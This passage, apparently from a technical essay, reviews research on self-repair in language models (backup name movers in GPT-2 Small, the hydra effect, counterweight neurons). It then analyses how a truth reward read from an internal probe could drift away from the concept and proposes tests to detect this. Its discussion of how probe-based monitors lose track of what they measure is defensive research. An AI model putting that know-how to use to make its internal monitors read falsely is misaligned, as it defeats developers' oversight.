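| A later MLP layer | −1 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Logit of "Canberra" | 5 | 4 |

The direct effect of ablating head A is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its normal output, which is −3. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, which is −1. The difference between them is the compensation:

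total effect = direct effect + change in later contributions

−1 = −3 + 2

The direct and total effects together show that head A normally contributes a lot and that later components restore two-thirds of the loss when it is ablated. Head A would seem to matter little if we measured only the total effect, and we would expect the logit to fall to 2 without it if we measured only the direct effect. Without compensation, we would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a head also deprives later components of information they might use.

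The compensation in this example comes from two kinds of change. Head B raises the logit by 1.5 more than before, so it now does part of what head A did. The MLP layer, which normally lowers the logit, now lowers it by 0.5 less. Each unit of that reduction compensates as much as a unit added by head B, but the MLP layer isn't doing any of what head A did.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They wanted to know how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right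 name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

To find the heads with a large direct effect, they replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only along paths that didn't pass through other heads. These paths could pass through MLP layers, so this measure is slightly broader than the direct effect defined above.

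Three heads in the last few layers stood out for raising the margin. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave most weight to the right name and copied it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. In a test of copying, each put the given name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

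Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that now had a direct effect on the margin. They picked the eight strongest and called them backup name movers.

The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the margin, so it can only help after the ablation if its behaviour changes.

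In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that gradient descent is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow part of what a model does. The sentences in this experiment came from 15 templates, so two heads that look interchangeable here might do different things in other text.

The researchers also tested whether their full circuit for the task, 26 heads in seven groups, was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit alone and from the whole model, then compared the margins. The two margins were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even with the backups included, the circuit doesn't fully predict the effect of removing heads from the model.

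The MLP layers showed a similar pattern. The model could still do the task with any one of them removed, except the first, but it failed when all the layers after the first were removed. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why. They acknowledge that GPT-2 Small is far smaller than current models, and their check of GPT-2 Medium, the next larger version, was preliminary.

They guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A network trained this way has to predict well when parts are missing, so it would benefit from backups.

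### The hydra effect in a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's contribution again.

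For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the others hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation by a later attention layer the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top answer. When they ablated an attention layer that had been raising this logit, the MLP layers lowered it less.

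To explain the difference between these responses, McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with an input u, an earlier component x that normally equals u, and an output

y = x + f(x, u)

where *f* is a later component. They consider two versions of *f*:

erasure: *f* = −x

self-repair: *f* = 0 if x = u, and *f* = u otherwise

Suppose u is 3 and a researcher ablates x by setting it to 0. With erasure, the later component normally cancels x, so the output is 0 before and after the ablation. With self-repair, the later component normally adds nothing but supplies the missing 3 after the ablation, so the output stays at 3.

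In both versions, the direct effect is −3, the total effect is 0, and the later contribution rises by 3, so comparing direct and total effects cannot distinguish a contribution that something else replaced from one that never affected the output. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the later component's contribution was negative before the ablation. In the paper's equations, "self-repair" refers only to the replacement case, but under the broader definition above, erasure that weakens after the ablation also counts because it offsets some of the damage.

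For each ablated attention layer, the researchers summed the changes in all later contributions and compared the total with the lost direct effect across all prompts. Compensation was strongest for middle layers, where later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer past layer 13. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to restore. Ablating one of the last layers left few later layers to compensate.

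The relationship was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in downstream changes. This figure measures how consistently the later layers responded, not how much of the loss they restored. If they always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the figure would be 100%.

Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less after the ablation. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The 92% is therefore strong evidence of compensation but weak evidence of the hydra effect in the strict sense, even though the paper attributes it to the hydra effect.

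DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or similar techniques that skip whole layers. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 Small.

The experiment's main limitation is that it measured whole layers. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so it can rise because one head has taken over or because a negative head now subtracts less. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of head in GPT-2 Small. The experiment also used only one model and only factual prompts.

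McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the hydra effect occurs for features as well as output logits. Suppose an attention layer helps the model represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, which makes a correction more likely. After someone ablates that layer, the correction's logit might recover because a later layer recomputes whether the sentence is true, or because a later layer responds to other corrections earlier in the text. Only recomputing the truth value would restore the concept, and the logit alone doesn't show whether that happened. The researchers say that distinguishing these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

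### Ablating the main heads first

An ordinary ablation tends to miss backups, because a backup does little while the main heads are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper from July 2026, therefore test every candidate head twice. They ablate it in the intact model and again in a model from which they have already removed the main heads. Each time, they measure how much the ablation changes the model's output probabilities. A head's score is

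effect with the main heads removed − effect in the intact model

A backup should have a high score, while a head that matters equally in both models scores zero.

They prove that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to identify a backup. In their example, a logit includes the term

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they aren't, and b is the backup's output, which is normally 1. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the whole term depends on b.

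Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads, using 96 sentences from one template. The method ranked the documented backups above the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation and 0.76 for ablation effects measured only in the damaged model. The comparison with the intact model therefore matters. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that caused similar damage, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

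The AUC overstates how well the method picks out individual backups. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the backups by their behaviour after the name movers were removed, which favours any method that removes the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues used the intact model to identify a second set of five likely backups, based on which names each head attended to and copied. Three of the five were also on the original list. The method's AUC for this set was 0.98, compared with 0.44 for single ablation.

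Another method did almost as well on the original list without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies to backups with no effect at all in the intact model and to measurements of each head by itself. The real backups were already contributing to the margin, as these direct contributions show:

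| Heads | Intact model | Without the three name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The changes in the heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the change in the margin because other components contribute too.)

The name movers' direct contribution was almost as large as the whole margin, yet the margin fell by only 11% without them. The eight backups tripled their contribution, but slightly more than half of the compensation from heads came from the other 133 heads. Part of that share probably came from a negative name mover subtracting less, since one of the two negative name movers was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution changed most.

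Removing all eleven heads together, both name movers and backups, lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. But these heads had directly contributed 3.09 to the margin, so other components must also have compensated for more than half of that loss. About half of the original margin remained.

To check that the backups' response carried some of the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. When they instead weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the average size of the backups' outputs rose steadily, ending 15% above normal. Self-repair was therefore gradual in this experiment, unlike the switch in McGrath and colleagues' toy equation.

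The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much each head contributed to the repair, using four types of main head and three prompt formats for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random tokens. In every model, removing ten heads chosen by their method, along with the main heads for this task, did more damage than removing ten random heads. On average, though, removing heads chosen by a gradient-based method that used only the intact model did slightly more damage than removing those chosen by their method. Gong and colleagues' method also requires knowing the main heads in advance, and GPT-2 Small is the only model in the study with a documented list of backups to check against.

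### Self-repair during fine-tuning

All of these experiments ablated parts of a network whose weights stayed fixed. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how further training changes self-repair. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 6,360 sentences from the name-completion task for 1 to 100 epochs (passes through the data). The average margin rose to 6.3 after one epoch, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100.

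The original heads' existing behavior strengthened, and additional heads began to perform the same function. After three epochs, head 10 in layer 10, previously a backup, behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they worked against the task.

The researchers measured self-repair for one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, by comparing the effect of ablating it with its direct effect. Self-repair grew roughly linearly during fine-tuning until its behaviour shifted abruptly. They describe this as an initial investigation and suggest dropout together with a growing number of backup heads as the explanation, but they didn't test it.

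The model may not have become better at repairing itself, because self-repair is measured in logits and fine-tuning made the logit contributions larger. If a head contributes 2 logits and later components restore 70% of that, self-repair is 1.4. If fine-tuning triples the head's contribution to 6 and later components still restore 70%, self-repair rises to 4.2. The result also covers only one head in one small model, on the same task the model was fine-tuned on.

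Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on corrupted data, which showed that backups can fail to preserve an ability. In one version, every sentence ended with an unrelated name instead of the right one. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the backups had changed in a similar way. In another version, the sentences ended with the repeated name, and after five epochs the margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Ablating the name movers doesn't change the backups' weights, but training can change the weights of every head that affects the output.

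## What causes self-repair, and whether it is evidence of a copy

GPT-2 Small can still give the right name after its name mover heads are removed. A second group of heads may have computed the name separately, in which case the network has duplicate machinery and might have something similar for truth. But other components may instead have stopped suppressing the name, which doesn't require a second copy. Whether self-repair is evidence of a copy therefore depends on which proposed cause is right.

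### Broken components during training

McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect puzzling because it protects a model against layer ablation, which never happens in normal use, so the parameters that provide this protection seem wasted. They suggest that the protection is useful during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a network that can still predict well without it will have a lower loss. They call this "natural dropout".

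If this were the main cause, it would be a good reason to expect copies, because training would favour networks that can do the same work in two places, and computing truth twice would be one way to do that. But McGrath and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture and didn't test it. A test would have to find components that break during training and show that self-repair increases afterwards.

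There is also some anecdotal evidence against natural dropout as the cause of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) mention in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that two common kinds of head don't seem to be repaired, those that look at the previous token and those that continue repeated sequences. Models use these heads in almost every text, so losing one during training should be especially harmful. If natural dropout caused self-repair, these heads should be repaired more than most.

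### Rescaling, and neurons that subtract less

Earlier studies of self-repair used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda measured it on ordinary text, using a million tokens from the training data of the Pythia models. They ablated one attention head at a time and looked at the 2% of tokens where that head had contributed most to the right answer. For many heads in the later layers, the components after the ablated head partly compensated for its loss, and this held across several model families. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the right token's logit went up after the ablation.

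Part of this comes from the normalisation step at the end of the network. The model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large contribution usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution is divided by less:

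change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The model recovers more than half of the head's contribution even though no other component has changed its output.

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text, S fell on 91% of tokens. When they replaced it with zeros, S fell on every token. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair instead of the direct effect, which would be a smaller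 amount.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that subtract less from the logit after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In their example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, so ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

A few neurons can have a large effect of this kind. The researchers ablated one head in Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of tokens, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible change from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. The researchers also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the few strong neurons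 would be only part of the response.

Attention heads can subtract too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts that McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the prediction of the right name is weaker when it reaches this head, so the head suppresses it less. According to Rushing and Nanda, this explains some of the backup behaviour in the name-completion task. It would also explain why a negative name mover subtracts less after the name movers are ablated.

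### Heads that can do the same job

The subtracting components need not be able to do what the ablated component did. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the compensating components can. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. For example, several heads might be able to copy a name to the output. The earliest one copies it and also leaves a signal that the name has been copied, so the others copy less. If the earliest head is ablated, that signal is missing, and a later head copies the name.

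The backup name movers fit this description fairly well. Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in ordinary text, outside the artificial sentences of the name-completion task. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names there too. Some heads in other models also contribute less when someone adds their own output to their input, which is expected if that output signals that the task is already done. Other heads contribute more, so this is not a general rule.

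This is the best evidence that self-repair sometimes involves a second mechanism capable of the same work. But a second mechanism isn't necessarily a second representation of the concept. The main and backup name movers both use information in the residual stream to select the right name. If they rely on the same variable, only the final step of copying the name to the output is duplicated. A reward read from that variable would have no copy to drift to, but one read from the backup heads' output could drift separately, at least on texts where the main heads do all the copying.

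### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found components opposing each other in unablated models. They recorded what each layer added to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens and calculated the cosine between every pair of layers. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. The average cosine was usually between −0.15 and −0.3, and the lowest was about −0.4. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way.

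Unrelated random vectors in a stream with 4,096 dimensions would have cosines very close to zero, so even these small values are unlikely to be chance. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. The pattern is also learned. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger later.

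To check that the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers rescaled the first layer's contribution before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew almost linearly as they increased the contribution and shrank almost linearly as they reduced it. When they removed the contribution, some layers, mainly early ones, wrote in its direction instead of against it. Someone who saw only this ablation might have thought that a backup had switched on.

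Cancellation between adjacent layers can't explain all self-repair. The two model families without it were GPT-2 and Phi, and researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these families may lack it because of dropout. Dropout might therefore encourage backups, as Wang and colleagues guessed, and discourage this kind of cancellation, but neither idea has been tested.

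### A fixed opposing gain

In an October 2026 paper, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair happens mainly because some later components always oppose an earlier signal by a fixed proportion, even in the intact model. When a researcher weakens the signal, the opposition weakens with it, which looks like compensation.

Their experiment is similar to the truth example. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, and they used only pairs that the model judged correctly. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

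They set the core's activation to chosen points on a scale, which they call the dose, instead of deleting the core. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of −1 replaces it with the core's activation on the paired statement, which has the opposite truth value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, so the core carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

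Ordinary ablations also fall on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose where. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, three times as far below the midpoint as the false statement. An ablation meant to remove the signal therefore makes the neuron indicate "false" more strongly than a false statement would.

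The team then measured how much each later component contributed at each dose. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the paired statement, at the mirrored dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they propose that

contribution = own + gain × dose

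where "own" and "gain" are fixed numbers for each component. They call a component with a negative gain a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. They tested 81 neurons and other directions in the weights downstream of the core. In 68 of them the gain was reliably different from zero, and these comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

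One of the counterweights is neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its output raises the logit of "false" and similar words. Its fitted values are −0.39 for "own" and −0.40 for the gain, which give these contributions in logits:

| Dose on the core | Predicted contribution | Measured, true statements | Measured, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
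| −1 (value from the paired statement) | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.09 | +1.24 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 | +1.73 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin by almost 0.8. When the core is set to the opposite value, the neuron barely lowers it, so the margin is about 0.8 higher than if the neuron's effect had stayed the same. This doesn't require anything to switch on. The researchers fitted the line to the neuron's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and it predicted those at +½ and −½ to within about 2% of the neuron's range. Beyond −1, the measurements depart from the line and eventually level off, so the proposed law covers only the normal range.

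Two further results support the idea that counterweights respond directly to the core. Components whose reading weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The same components also responded in the base models, before instruction tuning, so the arrangement comes from pretraining.

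The count of 68 covers components that respond to the core, but a straight line fits some of their responses much better than others. It explains 98% of the variation for the Mistral neuron but less than 20% for several other components. On held-back doses, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The researchers chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere. Outside this task, they tested only the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, all with negative gains.

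Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, which were the most prominent counterweights in three of the four models. Normalisation also couldn't have made a component switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one activation with another of similar size or larger, which doesn't shorten the residual stream as deletion does. They say that studies using deletion still need to control for normalisation.

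### What this means for a copy

A backup that computes truth independently is like the second number in the two-number model. If the probe reads the backup and prediction rarely uses it, a reward attached to the probe could push the backup away from truth while barely reducing prediction accuracy.

A counterweight that reads the original signal has no separate representation of truth that could become distorted. When the original shifts, the counterweight's activation shifts with it. Training could still change the counterweight's weights, but its output already affects the intact model's predictions, so this would normally change the prediction loss. The same is true of anti-erasure neurons and of heads that suppress the current prediction. Normalisation doesn't represent any concept. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most self-repair, self-repair gives little reason to expect copies.

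But the "own" term means their law doesn't rule out copies. At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements in a pair, so a component can contribute to the verdict only if it uses other information that differs between them. For the Mistral neuron, this other information accounts for about half of its normal contribution. Across the 47 components for which the researchers could calculate the split, a median of 39% of the normal contribution came from the core.

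Later components must therefore get information about truth from somewhere besides the one or two core neurons. It could come from a second representation of truth, but it could also come from other neurons that write along the same direction as the core, and those would not amount to a copy.

Some components labelled "counterweights" behave much like backups. In 19 of the 52 counterweights the fitted "own" value is positive, although only two are above 0.1. The largest is +0.30, for a direction written by an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral. This direction has a gain of −0.08, and it supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is set to the opposite value. A backup that uses separate information and is partly held down by the main signal would produce the same pattern. The fitted line explains only 44% of this direction's variation, so the direction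 is not a clear example, but it shows that a negative gain is not enough to distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A component's contribution at a dose of 0 is more informative, because a backup should still support the right answer there.

For this reason, the seven negative gains in GPT-2 Small don't show that its backup heads only counteract other heads. The documented backups already favoured the right name before anyone ablated the name movers. They remain the best-supported case of duplication in this literature, but the function they clearly duplicate is copying a name to the output, so self-repair is weak evidence that a network holds a second version of a concept such as truth.

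### From ablation to slow drift

Ablation is also very different from training with an attached reward, because it changes activations suddenly while all the weights stay fixed. Rushing and Nanda warn that it can produce activations that no real text would, so some of the apparent repair may be a side effect with no role in normal operation. An attached reward moves activations in small steps, which keep them close to their normal range at first, while the rest of the network keeps learning.

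A component with a fixed gain would react to any shift, however small, while a backup that acts only when the main signal fails would not react to a small one. The fixed-gain explanation therefore makes self-repair weaker evidence for copies but more relevant to gradual drift. If it is correct, a reward might drift even when it is read from the same representation that prediction uses, because later layers would undo part of the shift before it reaches the output. None of these papers proposes this, and the calculation below is an inference from their results.

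Let m be the displacement of the shared concept, as in the two-number model, and suppose that later layers offset a fraction ρ of it. The prediction loss is then

½(1 − ρ)²m²

The reward is read before the offset, so it still pushes with strength λc, where c is the probe's weight on the concept. Under gradient flow,

speed of m = λc − (1 − ρ)²m

so m settles at

λc/(1 − ρ)²

With λ = 0.1 and c = 1, this gives:

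| Fraction offset (ρ) | Final shift in the readout | Compared with no offset | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1× | 0.005 |
| 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.9× | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4× | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 11× | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100× | 0.5 |

At ρ = 0.7, a false statement that used to score −1 ends at +0.11. The shift also takes about 11 times as long to settle, so a short training run might end before then. The loss still rises, and developers who watch it closely might notice, but without the offset a shift of this size would have raised it to about 0.62.

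The value of 0.7 comes from McGrath and colleagues, who measured how much of a lost logit later layers restored after an ablation. Nobody has measured the same fraction for a displaced concept, and it could be much smaller. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, later components restored only 6% to 27% of the lost verdict. A fraction in that range would let the concept move 1.1 to 1.9 times as far.

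The calculation also assumes that later layers offset the displacement but leave the truth signal unchanged, whereas a simple counterweight reduces both by the same proportion. The network was trained to predict with the counterweight in place, so its other parts already compensate for the weaker signal. The original loss of ½m² therefore includes the counterweight's effect, and there is no extra drift.

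The extra drift can occur only if later layers can distinguish the displacement from the truth. A second, partial source of information about truth would be enough, and the "own" contributions suggest that one may exist. This source wouldn't have to be a full copy, because it would only need to keep predictions roughly right. The reward wouldn't have to read it, and would drift because it reads the original.

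Later layers might also offset some directions and not others. Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases in which adjacent layers opposed each other and estimated how the later layer responds to small changes in the previous layer's contribution. In each case, they looked at the 50 directions that made up the largest shares of that contribution. The later layer cancelled changes along some directions almost completely and increased changes along the others by about half. A displacement along a cancelled direction would have a ρ close to 1, and almost nothing would limit it. Along a reinforced direction, ρ would be about −0.5, and the concept would move less than half as far as it would with no offset.

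These 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in the layer's contribution, and the researchers didn't check whether any of them represented truth. A layer might also remove a signal from one direction and write it along another, in which case the displacement would move with the signal and still affect the predictions.

An ablation can't reveal what happens when later layers learn to correct for the drift during training. Suppose they learn to subtract a constant b from the concept, so that the prediction loss becomes ½(m − b)². If m and b learn equally fast,

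speed of m = λc − (m − b)

speed of b = m − b

The gap between m and b settles at λc/2, but both keep growing at a rate of λc/2. With λ = 0.1 and c = 1, the concept has moved by about 50 after 1,000 time units. The prediction loss is 0.00125, a quarter of its value when the later layers were fixed. This drift requires neither a copy nor any self-repair in the original network.

A constant shift is a mild form of drift, but the same equations apply if confident tone leaks into the truth representation and later layers learn to subtract it. Later layers could do this if tone is also represented elsewhere in the residual stream, which is likely because tone helps predict text. A reward read from the truth representation would increase the leak if the training texts sound confident on average. The prediction loss alone would not stop this drift, but weight decay, a penalty on changes to the output,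 or a short training run could limit it.

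## Detecting a copy and tying the readout to the concept in use

### Refitting the readout after training

A developer can check a truth reward for drift by comparing its readout with a new probe:

1. Before training, apply the readout to a set of labelled true and false statements and record its AUC.
2. After training, run the same statements through the trained network and apply the readout again with its old weights.
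3. Fit a new probe to some of the new activations and test it on the rest.

If the new probe separates true statements from false ones and the old readout no longer does, the readout has stopped tracking the concept. Suppose the readout in the two-number model uses only the copy, h2, and confident tone has leaked into h2 at q = 3. The old readout's AUC is then about 0.68, while a new probe that puts its weight on h1 can reach an AUC of 1.

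This test can't distinguish a drifted copy from a single rotated representation. It also can't detect a copy that hasn't drifted yet, because h1 and h2 still agree.

If every true statement in the test sounds confident and every false one sounds hesitant, a readout that partly tracks tone will look better at detecting truth than it is. The test therefore needs true statements that sound hesitant and false ones that sound confident. Developers should also compare average scores, because AUC doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

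### Swapping the concept's value

To find out whether prediction and the reward use the same representation, one has to change that representation and watch both. Fel and colleagues use a swap of this kind to measure how much one output relies on a concept. Applied to two outputs at once, it would work like this:

1. Take two similar texts, one containing a false statement and the other a true one.
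2. At some layer, choose a direction v, of length 1, along which the activations change with truth.
3. Replace the false text's activation along v with the true text's. If h is the activation on the false text and k the activation on the true one, the result is h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · k)v.
4. Let the network continue from h′, and record how much the prediction and the reward change.

For "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the network should stop predicting a correction, and the reward should rise by the usual gap between a false statement and a true one. If the prediction changes but the reward rises by less, part of the readout comes from outside the swapped representation. In the two-number model, the full gap is 2. Swapping h1 alone raises the readout by 2c1, which is half the full gap if the probe weights the two numbers equally.

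However, the result depends on the choice of v. In this model, the difference between average activations on true and false statements points along (1, 1), so a swap along it changes both numbers. The prediction switches and the readout rises by the full 2, so the swap doesn't reveal the copy. Searching for a direction that switches the prediction doesn't solve this, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) both switch it exactly.

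Using the probe's own weights as v is also risky, because the direction that best detects a concept is not always the best one for changing how a model uses it. In Fel and colleagues' bird experiments, a model trained not to rely on the background reached about 90% accuracy on the hardest group of images when the background direction was the difference of averages, and about 80% when it was the weights of a fitted probe.

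A test in the opposite direction could expose the copy. One would calculate which small changes in the activations affect the prediction, remove those directions from the probe's weights, and shift the activations along the remainder. In the two-number model with equal weights, the remainder is (0, 0.5), and shifting along it raises the reward without changing the prediction. This test is inferred from the two-number model and is not an established method. In a real network, there would almost always be some remainder, so the test should measure how far the reward can rise before the prediction loss does. A large rise doesn't prove that a second representation exists, because a probe with a long, badly aligned weight vector would also produce one, but such a probe is equally dangerous for the reward.

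The test also suggests fixing the probe by permanently removing that remainder. In the model, the probe then reads only h1 and loses any accuracy that came from averaging h1 and h2. It would be easier to know which part to keep if training had first concentrated the concept in a known place, as in the concept-flag experiment.

A swap can also fail to change the prediction even though the prediction uses the concept. A later layer may recompute truth from the text, or the network may read truth at a different token. A developer who tried only one layer might then conclude that prediction doesn't need a representation that it normally uses.

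### Five levels of monitoring

"The concept is still readable" can mean several things, and Fel and colleagues distinguish five of them according to how much of the original probe a developer has to replace:

| Level | Method | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuse the original linear probe | The old readout still tracks the concept |
| 2 | Fit a new linear probe at the same layer | A weighted sum can still read the concept there |
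| 3 | Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is there in some form |
| 4 | Fit a probe at another layer | The network carries the information elsewhere |
| 5 | Have a separate model judge the input or output | The text reveals the concept |

A reward that keeps using the old readout needs level 1. Success at level 5 says nothing about what the trained network represents.

These levels locate information, but they don't show which of it the model uses to make predictions. The refit test compares only levels 1 and 2. If a copy has drifted and the original is at a later layer, the concept might reappear only at level 4. A developer would still need a swap to find out whether the prediction depends on the representation the new probe found.

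Comparing the levels did narrow down what happened in the long Mistral run, where new linear probes worked after the original harmfulness probe had failed. Nonlinear probes improved the AUC by only another 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control run without a harmfulness penalty, so there was little sign that the concept had moved into a nonlinear form.

Although the penalty acted at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The change was therefore wider than a copy branching off just before layer 19, which would have left the earlier probes intact. Because probes at other layers can also lose accuracy, an old one isn't necessarily a safe substitute for the probe used in training.

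### Reading the reward in a frozen reference model

A frozen reference model prevents drift in the readout, because training can change the reward only by changing the text.

Goodfire ran its hallucination experiment on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers fitted one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, applied to the frozen reference model, scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores supplied the reward. The researchers multiplied each score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so that Gemma couldn't earn a high reward with unreadable text.

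The 58% reduction in hallucinations, measured after 360 training steps, includes choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections each time. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in an answer improved the rest of it | 35 |
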